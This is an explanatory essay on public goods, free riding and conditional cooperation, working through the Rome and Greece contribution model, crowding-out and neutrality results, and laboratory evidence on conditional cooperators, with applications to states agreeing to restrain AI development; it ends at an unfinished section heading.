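# Matching and conditional cooperation in public goods: theory, experiments, and what they imply for states restraining AI

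## What is a public goods problem, and what does it mean to match?

A public good benefits every party, whether or not that party helped provide it. Clean air, national defence and a stable climate are the usual examples. Each party therefore has a reason to leave contributing to others, and if enough do, too little of the good is produced, or none. Matching is one family of remedies, in which each party makes its own contribution depend on what the others contribute. Researchers describe this as "I will if you will", but they use that phrase for quite different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence about another.

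### Public goods and free riding

Economists usually define a public good by two properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and Richard Musgrave in 1959. The good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep non-payers out. A grain of rice has neither property. A film in a cinema is more or less non-rivalrous, but the cinema can turn people away. Fish in the open sea are non-excludable but rivalrous, since anyone may catch them and each catch leaves fewer for the rest. Technology can change whether something is a public good. Radio was one until broadcasters found ways to shut out people who had not paid.

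Samuelson put the difference more sharply a year later, in a passage that the non-profit KEI reproduces in *Social Goods*. The amounts people consume of a private good add up to the total, whereas each person's consumption of a public good equals the total. One unit of a public good, paid for once, therefore counts toward everyone's consumption, and all the arithmetic below follows from that.

Free riding means enjoying a public good while contributing nothing, or less than one's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning behind it. If the others produce the good, I get it without contributing, and if they don't, my contribution alone won't produce it, so I do better not to contribute. When everyone reasons this way, the good is never produced. This is still a free rider problem, although there are no free riders because there is no good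 to enjoy. David Hume observed in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, since each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand neighbours cannot.

The encyclopedia distinguishes contributing by pooling resources from contributing by limiting one's own actions, as when factories pollute less. Cutting carbon emissions is an example of the second kind. Each country bears the cost of its own cuts, every country shares the benefit, and no world government can force a country to make them. AI restraint means that a state forgoes development or deployment that it could carry out and expects to gain from. It may have the same structure as cutting emissions if the dangers it averts would have reached every state. A state that offers to hold back if its rival does is offering to match.

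### Four players with twenty tokens each

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from one simple game. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, ran in Zurich, four players hold 20 tokens each. A player can keep tokens or put them into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put in nothing. If g is a player's own contribution, her payoff is

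20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

*Conditional cooperation* (Gächter 2006) describes the general design. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by a number greater than 1 and splits the result equally among a group large enough that each player gets back less than one token from each token she contributes. Here the multiplier is 1.6 and the group has four members, so she gets back 0.4 tokens. This design has become fairly standard. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large representative samples in six OECD countries, used the same multiplier and group size, with 10 units of money per player.

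A player who contributes one token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, so she loses 0.6. The other three players get 0.4 each, so the group receives 1.6 in total from a token worth 1.

If all four players keep everything, each ends with 20 tokens. If all four give everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If three give everything and the fourth keeps her 20, she ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the three givers end with 24 each. If only one gives everything and the others keep theirs, the giver ends with 8 and the others with 28 each.

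An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If players care only about their own money, the only equilibrium in this game is for everyone to keep everything, because each token given costs the giver 0.6 no matter what the others do. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one party without harming another. The equilibrium is inefficient, since all four players could have had 32 instead of 20. But efficiency is a weak standard and has little to do with fairness. The outcome of 44, 24, 24 and 24 is also efficient, because the free rider already has the most anyone can get, so any change would leave her with less.

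### Two countries with an income of twelve each

A selfish player in the token game contributes all or nothing, but most real public goods don't work that way. A country that cares about clean air will pay for some of it even if its neighbours pay for none, but it will pay too little. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) models two such countries, Rome and Greece. In the simplest case, each has an income of 12 and they have the same tastes.

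Rome contributes g to the public good and Greece contributes h, so the total is G = g + h. Each privately consumes the rest of its 12 units, which leaves x = 12 − g for Rome and y = 12 − h for Greece. Rome's utility is ln G + ln x and Greece's is ln G + ln y. Because of the logarithms, each further unit of the public good or private consumption adds less utility than the one before. Since ln G + ln x = ln(G × x), we can rank outcomes for Rome by multiplying G by x.

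Suppose that each country decides on its own. One more unit of the public good is worth 1/G to Rome, and one more unit of private consumption is worth 1/x. Rome keeps contributing until the two are equal, so that G = x:

g + h = 12 − g, which gives g = 6 − h/2.

By the same steps, h = 6 − g/2. Both equations hold only when g = h = 4. The total is G = 8, and each country has 8 left for itself. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proved that, under very weak assumptions, voluntary contributions of this kind have exactly one equilibrium.

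If both countries contribute the same amount t, each has utility ln(2t) + ln(12 − t), which is greatest when 1/t = 1/(12 − t), so the efficient contribution is t = 6. The total is then G = 12, and each country keeps 6. When acting alone, each country gives 4.

| Rome gives | Greece gives | Total G | Rome: G × x | Greece: G × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
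| 3 | 6 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 84 | 60 |

Moving from 64 to 72 would do the two countries as much good as raising both their incomes from 12 to about 12.7 while they still acted alone. Free riding therefore causes each country a moderate loss, equivalent to roughly 6% of its income, though other utility functions would give other figures.

The third row shows why the better outcome isn't stable on its own. If Greece gives 6, Rome's best reply is 6 − 6/2 = 3. Rome's payoff then rises to 81 and Greece's falls to 54, which is worse than the 64 Greece had when nobody cooperated.

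### The Samuelson condition

There is a general test for whether a society has the right amount of a public good. Ask each party how much private consumption it would give up for one more unit of the good, which economists call its marginal rate of substitution. Add up the answers. At an efficient amount, the sum equals the cost of one more unit. In symbols, with subscripts for the marginal utility of each thing and a cost of 1,

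U_G / U_x (Rome) + U_G / U_y (Greece) = 1.

Theodore Bergstrom's lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* explain why using the example of two flatmates choosing how large a flat to rent. If together they would pay more for an extra square foot than the landlord charges, both can gain by renting a bigger flat and splitting the cost suitably. If together they would pay less, both can gain from a smaller one. When the amounts they would pay add up to the landlord's price, they can't both gain by changing the size.

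In the two-country economy, Rome's marginal rate of substitution is x/G and Greece's is y/G. When each gives 4, the sum is 8/8 + 8/8 = 2. The two countries would jointly pay 2 for another unit that costs 1, but neither buys it, because each compares the full cost with its own half of the benefit. When each gives 6, the sum is 6/12 + 6/12 = 1, which is efficient because it equals the cost of a unit.

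The condition determines how much to supply but not who pays. Here it is x + y = G, and since the two incomes total 24, G must be 12 however the countries split the cost. (With other utility functions, the efficient total can depend on the split.) In the last row of the table, Rome gives 5 and Greece gives 7, which is as efficient as 6 each. But Greece scores 60 there, less than the 64 it gets without cooperation, so it would sensibly refuse. Both countries gain only if neither pays more than 6⅔.

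### Three things that "matching" can mean

Suppose that an observer sees Rome give 6 and Greece give 6, year after year. At least three explanations fit.

Matching can be a preference, since some people like to give when others give, even with no prospect of reward. Experimenters call them conditional cooperators, and Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, describes them as people whose contributions rise with what they believe the group contributes on average. Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Why social preferences matter*, insist that this reciprocity is "fundamentally different" from cooperating in repeated dealings because one expects to profit later. To isolate the preference, Fischbacher and colleagues had their 44 students play the token game once and told them so beforehand, so a student who offered to give more if the others gave more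 couldn't have been building a reputation for later rounds. If Rome had such a preference, ln G + ln x would be the wrong utility function for it, and the prediction of 4 each would no longer follow.

Matching can also be a strategy. Suppose Rome and Greece are as selfish as before, but they meet again every year. Each gives 6 as long as the other did so last year, and permanently returns to 4 after any lapse. Cheating lifts Rome from 72 to 81 for one year, a utility gain of ln(81/72), or about 0.118. Every year after that, Rome gets 64 instead of 72, a loss of ln(72/64), which is also about 0.118. Rome therefore keeps giving 6 if the later losses, discounted to the present, add up to at least the one-year gain. This happens when Rome values next year's utility at least half as much as this year's. If Greece needs two years to notice the cheating, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.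 If both know which year is the last, the threat fails, because neither has anything to lose by cheating in the final year, so neither has anything to lose in the year before it, and so on back to the start.

Signs of this calculation appear in laboratory experiments. Gächter compares groups that stay together for ten rounds with groups that the experimenter reshuffles after every round. In most such experiments the stable groups contribute more, which he takes to show that people recognise at once when cooperating can benefit them later. The reshuffled groups also contribute something, so strategy can't explain all of the cooperation.

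Finally, matching can be a binding rule. Suppose a treaty obliges Greece to contribute exactly what Rome contributes, and Greece cannot back out. Rome then chooses g to maximise ln(2g) + ln(12 − g), and picks 6. It needs no goodwill towards Greece and no second year, because each unit it gives now adds two to the total. A more flexible version is a matching rate, where a party binds itself to add a stated amount for each unit that another contributes. Both versions depend on the parties being unable to back out. Boadway and colleagues warn that such commitment "cannot be taken for granted", and mention the unkept promises of aid campaigns and of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

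The three explanations depend on different conditions, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. The strategy works only if the parties expect to deal with each other again, while the preference and the rule don't require this. The rule has no force unless something enforces the treaty. If the people in charge are replaced by others who don't care about reciprocity, only the preference disappears. A single-round experiment with students in Zurich measures a preference. A finance ministry may lack that preference and match anyway because it expects to gain, or it may have a strong preference but be unable to bind the next government. A theorem about binding rules assumes that the parties can bind themselves, so it can't be evidence that they can.

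Advocates of a global carbon price tend to conflate a taste for reciprocity with a rule that changes incentives. In *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2015) start from reciprocity as the basis of cooperation in repeated games and recommend a common commitment, one agreed rule for every participant. In *How to design climate negotiations*, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) also appeal to the science of cooperation to argue that a common commitment can succeed where individual commitments will not. But in *Global Carbon Pricing*, Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2015) describe countries that remain self-interested and an agreement that aligns their interests with the public good, which doesn't depend on a taste for reciprocity. The inference from such a taste to a common rule may well be sound, since people who like to reciprocate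 could welcome a rule that guarantees reciprocation, but it needs its own test. An experiment that compares a common commitment with individual pledges comes much closer to testing it than the single-round token game does.

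## What happens when one party contributes more on its own?

Without waiting for a treaty or attaching any condition, Rome could give 6 instead of 4, out of conscience or in the hope of shaming Greece. The effect depends on how Greece responds. The standard theory predicts that Greece will give less, because Rome's gift substitutes for its own, while theories of leadership predict that Rome's gift will encourage Greece to give more.

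### How Greece replies

Greece's best contribution is still h = 6 − g/2, which keeps its private consumption equal to G. Economists call this formula a reaction function because it gives one party's best contribution for every contribution the other might make. For each unit Rome adds, Greece contributes half a unit less.

To Greece, an extra unit from Rome is like an extra unit of income already spent on the public good. Greece would have spent only half of that income this way, so it keeps the other half by cutting its own contribution by half a unit.

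So when Rome goes from 4 to 6, Greece goes from 4 to 3, and G rises from 8 to 9 instead of 10. This is called crowding out, when some parties contribute less because another contributes more. Rome's score (G times its private consumption) drops to 54 and Greece's rises to 81, as in the earlier table with the roles reversed.

Even this modest gain depends on Rome sticking to its higher contribution. If Rome reconsidered after Greece's cut to 3, its best reply would be 4.5. Greece would then reply with 3.75, and the two would drift back to 4 each.

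When there are more countries, the others offset more of the increase. Suppose there are ten like these and one raises its gift by 2. Each of the other nine keeps its private consumption equal to G, so if G rises by r, each gives r less. Then 2 − 9r = r, so G rises by only 0.2.

If a purely selfish Rome could commit to a contribution before Greece chose, it would give less. Given Greece's reply, Rome's score would be (6 + g/2)(12 − g), or (144 − g²)/2, which is highest at g = 0. Greece would then give 6, G would fall to 6, and Rome would score 72, as much as under full cooperation. *Sequential vs. simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2010) tested a two-person game with this feature and found that players provided less in total when one moved before the other.

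### Moving income between contributors changes nothing

Perhaps Rome could do better by changing who has the money. Suppose Greece cares less about free riding than its budget allows it to show, and someone hands it a grant. Or suppose income moves the other way, from Greece to Rome:

| Income moved to Rome | Rome's income | Greece's income | Rome gives | Greece gives | Total G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
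| 0 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

When 2 units of income move from Greece to Rome, Rome's gift rises by 2 and Greece's falls by 2. The total stays at 8, and each country still consumes 8 privately, although Rome now has an income of 14 and Greece 10. This result is called neutrality, and it doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, proved it for any number of people with any mixture of tastes. Earlier writers had assumed that redistribution would change the total because some people put more of an extra dollar into the public good than others do.

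Warr assumes that there is one public good, that everyone faces the same price for it, and that everyone affected by the redistribution contributes something to it. He also assumes that people care about its total supply and not about who paid, and that each person takes prices and the others' gifts as given. In the proof, a contributor adjusts her gift until her marginal rate of substitution matches the prices, which fixes her private consumption once G is known. In the example, each country's private consumption equals G. The combined income of 24 therefore has to cover G of private consumption in Rome, G in Greece, and G of the public good, so 24 = 3G and G = 8. This calculation uses only the combined income, not how it is divided between the two countries.

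*On the private provision of public goods* extended the result. Its proof relies only on each person choosing what is best for her, without the calculus that Warr used (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*). It also states how far a redistribution can go. Tabarrok, in *A Geometric Proof of the Neutrality Theorem*, puts the theorem in plain terms: if consumers have convex preferences (roughly, they prefer mixtures to extremes) and no contributor loses more income than she was originally giving, there is a new equilibrium in which everyone changes her gift by exactly the change in her income. In the table that limit is 4, beyond which Greece has no gift left to cut and G begins to rise.

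This leads to a theorem that compulsory contributions increase the public good only if they exceed what the countries were already giving. Suppose an authority takes 2 from each country and spends the 4 on the public good. Each country cuts its voluntary contribution from 4 to 2, and G is still 8. If the authority takes 5 from each, both stop giving voluntarily and G is 10.

### Where neutrality breaks down

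I doubt that the real world is this neutral, and so do many economists. Faias and colleagues quote two who called such results "apparently implausible".

 Each known exception comes from dropping one of the assumptions.

The last row of the table drops the assumption that everyone contributes. Faias and colleagues describe how taking income from non-contributors can leave even them better off. Suppose Rome has 12 and ten small neighbours have 4 each. Rome gives 6 and the neighbours give nothing, so each neighbour scores 6 × 4 = 24. Now move half a unit from every neighbour to Rome. Rome's income is 17, it gives 8.5, and each neighbour scores 8.5 × 3.5 = 29.75. The neighbours have to act together, because half a unit from just one of them raises Rome's gift by only a quarter of a unit and lowers the donor's score to about 22.

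It may well be normal for people to contribute nothing. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in theory the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. He took this as evidence that the theory describes charity poorly.

Neutrality also fails when costs are unequal. Cornes and Hartley proved in *Aggregative Public Good Games* (2003) that moving income from a contributor with high costs to one with low costs raises the total and benefits every contributor, including the one who loses the income. Suppose a unit of the public good costs Rome 1 and Greece 1.5. With incomes of 12 each, G is 6.67 and Greece consumes 10. If Greece gives 1 unit of income to Rome, G rises to 6.78 and Greece's consumption rises to 10.17, because Greece can now contribute less. Greece can also lose by becoming more efficient. If it cut its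 cost from 1.5 to 1 at the original incomes, its score would fall from 66.7 to 64, because Rome would contribute less.

Price effects can also make neutrality fail. *On the private provision of public goods* has a single private good, so no relative price can change. In *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, contributors take into account that their gifts affect the relative prices of private goods, and neutrality fails even if all the countries are identical. This matters more for large economies than for individual donors, who can safely ignore their effect on prices.

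Another assumption behind complete crowding out is that people care only about the total contributed. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, supposed that donors also get some satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called warm glow. If Greece feels some warm glow, Rome's gift is no longer a perfect substitute for its own, so crowding out is incomplete.

Some exceptions make crowding out more severe. In Barbieri and Malueg (2014), *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, contributors know their own incomes but not each other's, and a proportional income tax spent on the public good can reduce voluntary contributions by more than it adds.

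### A unilateral cut before negotiations

Michael Hoel's *Global Environmental Problems* (1991) considers a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. If governments don't negotiate, other countries emit more in response, but total emissions still fall. If they do negotiate, the early cut changes what each country would get if the talks failed, and Hoel showed that total emissions can end up higher than if the country had acted selfishly.

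The two-country example shows how an early move weakens a negotiator. If neither country moves early, each scores 64 when talks fail, so both gain from an agreement on the efficient total of 12 as long as Rome contributes between 5⅓ and 6⅔. Now suppose Rome has bound itself to contribute 6 whatever happens. If talks fail, Greece contributes 3 and scores 81, while Rome scores 54. Greece will therefore reject any deal in which it contributes more than 5¼, so Rome must contribute between 6¾ and 7½ for both to gain. Even the low end of that range is more than Rome would have accepted before.

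The negotiated total is still 12 in this example, so the example shows the shift in bargaining power but not Hoel's stronger result about the total, which requires other payoffs. But the range of acceptable deals has shrunk from 1⅓ units to ¾ of a unit. If reaching a deal takes time and effort, the countries may not bother, and G would stay at 9. All this assumes that Greece believes Rome would keep giving 6 if the talks collapsed. A cut that Rome could easily reverse would weaken its bargaining position less.

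### Do people actually cut back?

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested crowding out with a game in which selfish players would give something. In the usual token game they give nothing, so they have nothing to cut. He put 108 students into groups of three and gave each student 7 tokens and a table of payoffs. In equilibrium each player gives 3 tokens, and the efficient symmetric outcome is 6 each. Some students played this game. Others played a version in which 2 of each player's tokens went to the public good automatically, which lowered the equilibrium voluntary gift to 1. If crowding out were complete, total contributions would be the same in both versions.

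The tax only partly crowded out voluntary contributions. Students gave an average of 2.78 tokens over 20 rounds without the tax and 3.35 with it, including the compulsory 2. The 2-token tax therefore raised contributions by 0.57 tokens, so crowding out was 71.5%. In the last round before each reshuffling of the groups, it was 84%.

Some of that 0.57 is mechanical, because the tax ruled out contributions of 0 or 1, which made up about 16% of choices in the untaxed game. Raising those choices to 2 would add about 0.25 to the average without anyone becoming more generous. Andreoni recognised the problem and also compared how often students gave 4 or more, which the tax can't have directly affected. Taxed students did so 38.9% of the time and untaxed students 25.6%. He suggests that people may dislike being taken advantage of, and that the tax limited how far others could exploit them. If so,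 the result is better evidence about the effect of a floor under everyone's contributions than about the effect of one party giving more alone.

The finding has not held up consistently. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. In Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, each subject divided money with a charity of her choice, starting from either $18 for herself and $2 for the charity, or $15 and $5. There was no crowding out when the instructions merely stated the starting amounts, but it was complete when they described the charity's share as a tax on the subject's income. The starting amounts were the same under both descriptions, so a theory in which only the final amounts matter can't explain the difference.

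In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) suspected that the answer also depends on how much others already give. They paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had been damaged by fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum towards books for the child, the student could add to it, and nobody else would. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and the student's budget fell by the same $6, crowding out was 97%. When the gift rose from $28 to $34, it was 82%. This fits warm glow, because once the child has plenty of books, the remaining reason to give is the pleasure of giving, which somebody else's donation can't supply. But the evidence for this decline in crowding out is fairly weak (p = 0.07).

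Those percentages describe responses to a tax. Rome's extra gift doesn't reduce Greece's income, so the relevant comparison is one where the foundation gives more and the student's budget stays the same. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also measured this, and found that for each extra dollar from the foundation, students cut their gifts by about 64 cents at the low level and about 42 cents at the high level. Greece's cut of 50 cents is between the two.

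Studies of real charities find much less crowding out. The estimates Andreoni cites range from 5% to 28%, and IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* also finds little evidence of it. *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017), a systematic review, found that results are inconsistent and depend on context. One reason for the gap between laboratory and field is that a charity that wins a grant may change its fundraising. Another is that donors who haven't heard of the grant can't respond to it. Governments watch each other's contributions rather closely, so on this point laboratory experiments may be the better guide to how states behave.

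### When others follow

The students in these experiments knew what their tokens were worth, so the second party had no reason to learn from the first. But people often don't know whether a public good is worth having, and someone who does know can show them by contributing to it. Barbieri and Malueg list several such theories, including those of Benjamin Hermalin (1998) and Lise Vesterlund (2003), in which a leader knows the quality of a charity or the productivity of a joint project and the others infer it from her contribution.

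For example, two players have one token each. A token given to the project pays each player 0, 0.75 or 1.5 tokens, with equal probability, and only the leader knows which. If the return is 0, the leader keeps her token. If it is 1.5, she gives it, since she gets back more than she gave. If it is 0.75, giving loses her 0.25 tokens but raises the pair's total. A follower who sees her give can rule out 0 and expects a return of 1.125, the average of 0.75 and 1.5, so he gives as well. When the return is 0.75, both then end with 1.5 tokens instead of 1, so the leader gains by giving.

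If the follower is told that the return is 0.75, he keeps his token, because giving it would leave him 0.25 worse off. The leader, who gave hers, ends with 0.75, and he ends with 1.75. Her gift is the same as before, but he no longer learns anything from it, and he exploits it.

*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) found that leading by example raised contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the return on contributions. When both players knew it, leading had no effect on total contributions. The researchers concluded that signalling rather than reciprocity explained the success of leadership in their experiment.

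Reciprocity may still raise contributions in other settings. Faias and colleagues describe a theory by Robert Sugden (1984) in which people feel obliged to contribute if others contribute as much as they should. If everyone agrees on what that amount is, the outcome is efficient. In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) studied a problem closer to pollution, where players profit from investments that harm the group. Followers invested 13% less in the harmful option when a leader set a good example than when there was no leader. That effect is real but small for a government that hopes its own emission cuts will lead many others to follow.

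A leader therefore has more influence when she knows something the others don't, and when her contribution costs enough that she wouldn't make it if the good were worthless. A country that shows that clean power is cheaper than its neighbours believed may change their minds. A country that makes a costly emissions cut whose benefits everyone already understands is relying on goodwill. So is a state that delays AI development when its rivals have already made up their minds about the danger.

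If Rome gives 6 instead of 4, it keeps 6 for itself and ends up worse off than before unless G reaches at least 10⅔. For that, Greece would have to act out of goodwill and raise its gift from 4 to at least 4⅔. If Greece acted selfishly, it would cut its gift to 3.

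## How many people cooperate only if others do?

Rome gains from giving more only if Greece responds with goodwill. Since 2001, economists have measured how common that goodwill is among individuals, mostly students. In most samples, about half to two thirds contribute more when others do. They usually add less than the others, though, and many stop when giving becomes more expensive.

### Twenty-one answers and a die

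When players contribute at the same time, a researcher sees only one number from each player and can't tell whether it depends on what that player expected from the others. Fischbacher and colleagues avoided this problem with the strategy method, in which each player says in advance what she would contribute for each possible contribution by the others. Their 44 students first answered ten questions about the rules of the token game, all correctly. Each student then chose her unconditional contribution, which was how many of her 20 tokens to contribute without knowing what anyone else would do. Next she filled in a table with 21 entries, one for each average contribution by the other three from 0 to 20 tokens, writing down what she would contribute in each case.

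Both decisions had to count for money, or students might have filled in the table carelessly. So at the end, one student threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member contributed according to her table, and the other three gave their unconditional contributions. Suppose the four had chosen unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and the die picked the member who chose 10. The other three gave 6 on average, so if her table listed 5 for that average, she gave 5. The project then held 23 tokens and paid each member 9.2, which left her with 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2.

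A selfish student should write 0 in all 21 places in her table. The others have already chosen by the time it applies, so her gift can't encourage them to give more. A gift in the unconditional choice might lead the student whose table applies to give more, but one token raises the average of three players by only a third of a token. A student who matched the average exactly would therefore add a third of a token, worth about 0.13 tokens to the first giver.

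Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators. Thirteen were free riders who put down 0 whatever the others gave. Six had hump-shaped schedules, roughly matching the others up to 10 tokens and then giving less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three, one always gave a single token and two followed no clear pattern.

Only four students matched the others exactly at every level. Conditional cooperators gave more than the others' average in just 11.9% of their entries, and most of those who did not match exactly deviated in their own favour. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* reports the average contribution at each level for 282 people who filled in the same kind of table. The last row below excludes the 24.8% who always gave nothing.

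| Others give on average | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift, everyone | 1.0 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Average gift, without free riders | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 13.3 |

If free riders are excluded, people on average give almost 5 tokens when the others give 5, and a third less than 20 when the others give 20. But few individuals behave like the average. When the others give 20, the standard deviation of the answers is 9.1, close to the maximum of about 10 on this scale. At least three quarters of the people must therefore have given fewer than 5 tokens or more than 15.

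*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier comparisons that found no statistical difference between how people fill in a table and how they act on the spot.

### Seventeen replications

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, gathered 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They noticed that researchers had not always used the same criteria to identify the types, so they wrote stricter ones. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, spell them out:

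- A conditional cooperator's gifts never fall and sometimes rise as the others give more, or the correlation between her gifts and theirs is at least 0.5.
- A free rider gives 0 at every level.
- An unconditional cooperator gives the same positive amount at every level.
- A triangle cooperator's gifts rise to a peak and then fall. This is the hump-shaped schedule.
- Anyone else belongs to a residual group.

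A player whose schedule fits both the first and the fourth description counts as a conditional cooperator only if she gives more when the others give everything than she gives on average across the schedule.

Under these definitions, 61.3% of people were conditional cooperators and 19.2% were free riders, according to figures quoted in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Unconditional cooperators were very rare.

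The 61.3% can include people who barely match others' contributions, because the definition depends on the direction of a schedule and not its size. A student who writes 0 in twenty places and 1 in the last counts as a conditional cooperator. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) distinguish "strong" conditional cooperators, who match the others one for one or very nearly. About a quarter of the participants in their own standard game were strong conditional cooperators, though the paper also cites a share of 38.8%. So even in samples where most people match to some degree, only a minority match fully.

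*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also has a newer data set of 2,938 people, in which 58.4% count as conditional cooperators. This is close to 61.3%, but it is weak evidence that the result replicates, because the classification uses only what each person gave in the first round. Anyone who gave between 10% and 90% of her budget counted as conditional, including people who would have given half regardless of what others gave.

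*Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) treats hump-shaped schedules as a strategy of partial exploitation rather than as mistakes, and shows in a model that this strategy can coexist stably with unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators are very rare in laboratory experiments, so it's unclear how much the model explains about the people who take part in them.

### Do people stay the same type?

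Baader and colleagues review several experiments that measured the same people more than once. Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) tested people three times over five months, and half were the same type each time. In a later study with a gap of four months, 66% of people kept their type in one version of the game and 59% in another. If people drew a new type at random each time, in the proportions that Thöni and Volk found, about 24% would be the same type three times running and 44% would repeat their type once. People are more consistent than that, but a third or more still change type within months. Two other studies found that conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

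Consistency across games is similarly mixed. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, had 232 American online workers play the token game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, one player chooses whether to cooperate, and a second player states how she would respond to either choice. Of those who cooperated only with a cooperator, 93.3% were also conditional cooperators in the token game, but so were 79.3% of all participants. Of those who never cooperated in the dilemma, only 34.6% were free riders in the token game, and more than half were conditional cooperators.

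The size of people's responses carried over better than their labels did. For each extra token the others contributed, players labelled conditional cooperators in the dilemma added about 0.83 tokens, and those labelled selfish added about 0.39.

#### When the payoffs change

Baader and colleagues tested whether people keep the same strategy when the cost of cooperating changes. In their first study, 106 online workers and 143 Nottingham students each played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and learned no results until the end. Over 70% of each group changed strategy at least once. Only 13% of the workers and 10% of the students cooperated conditionally in all eight games. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27% to 48% across the games.

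A person with stable tastes can switch in this way when the payoffs change. Suppose both players get 500 points if both cooperate, but the second player can get 600 by defecting, which leaves the first with 90. Suppose also that the second player dislikes being ahead, so that each point of her lead subtracts 0.3 points from what the outcome is worth to her. Defecting is then worth 600 − 0.3 × 510 = 447 to her, so she cooperates. If she can get 800 by defecting and the first player still gets 90, defecting is worth 800 − 0.3 × 710 = 587, so she defects. An observer would call her a conditional cooperator in the first game and a free rider in the second. Among the Nottingham students, this change in payoffs reduced the share of conditional cooperators from 37.8% to 28.0%.

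Selfish people who make mistakes could produce a similar pattern, since they would err less often when errors cost more. A second study therefore had 97 students each play 64 games as the second player, enough to estimate each person's tastes and error rate separately. The estimates worked for 70 of them. On average, these students placed a weight of 0.41 on the other player's payoff, and the weight was significantly positive for 64 of the 70. A model with selfish tastes and errors predicted 80% of choices correctly, and adding concern for the other player raised this to 89%. In the published version (2024), the researchers conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait".

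Thöni and Volk, by contrast, found similar shares of conditional cooperators in 17 experiments with different group sizes and returns. One possible reason is that their categories are broad. If people state their contributions in a table with 21 entries, someone who matches 30% of the others' gifts instead of 80% when the price of giving rises still counts as a conditional cooperator. If she can only cooperate or defect, the same drop in willingness may lead her to defect whatever the others do, which would make her a free rider.

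#### Differences between countries

The shares also vary between samples from different countries:

| Sample | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich students, Fischbacher and colleagues | 50% | 30% |
| Prague students, Katuščák and Miklánek | 57.6% | 12.0% |
| American online workers, Eichenseer and Moser | 79.3% | 13.8% |
| 17 replications, Thöni and Volk | 61.3% | 19.2% |

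Eichenseer and Moser note that an earlier American sample had 80.6% conditional cooperators, close to their own share. Americans may be more inclined to match. But the two teams that recruited workers on the same online platform got quite different results in the sequential dilemma. Eichenseer and Moser counted 57.8% as conditional cooperators, while Baader and colleagues found at most 48.1% in any of their eight games. Players in Prague also lost less by giving, because each token in the project paid every player 0.75 tokens instead of 0.4, which may explain why so few students there were free riders.

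Evidence from outside universities and online platforms is harder to compare. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) inferred the types of people in 134 Honduran villages from how they played over repeated rounds. It classified 48.4% as conditional cooperators, 8.5% as free riders and 3.1% as hump-shaped, while 40% fitted none of these types. Free riders made up about a quarter of the people on the path to low cooperation and almost none of those on the path to high cooperation. This doesn't establish that free riders caused the low cooperation, because someone who gave up on a failing group would also look like a free rider.

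### Why do people match?

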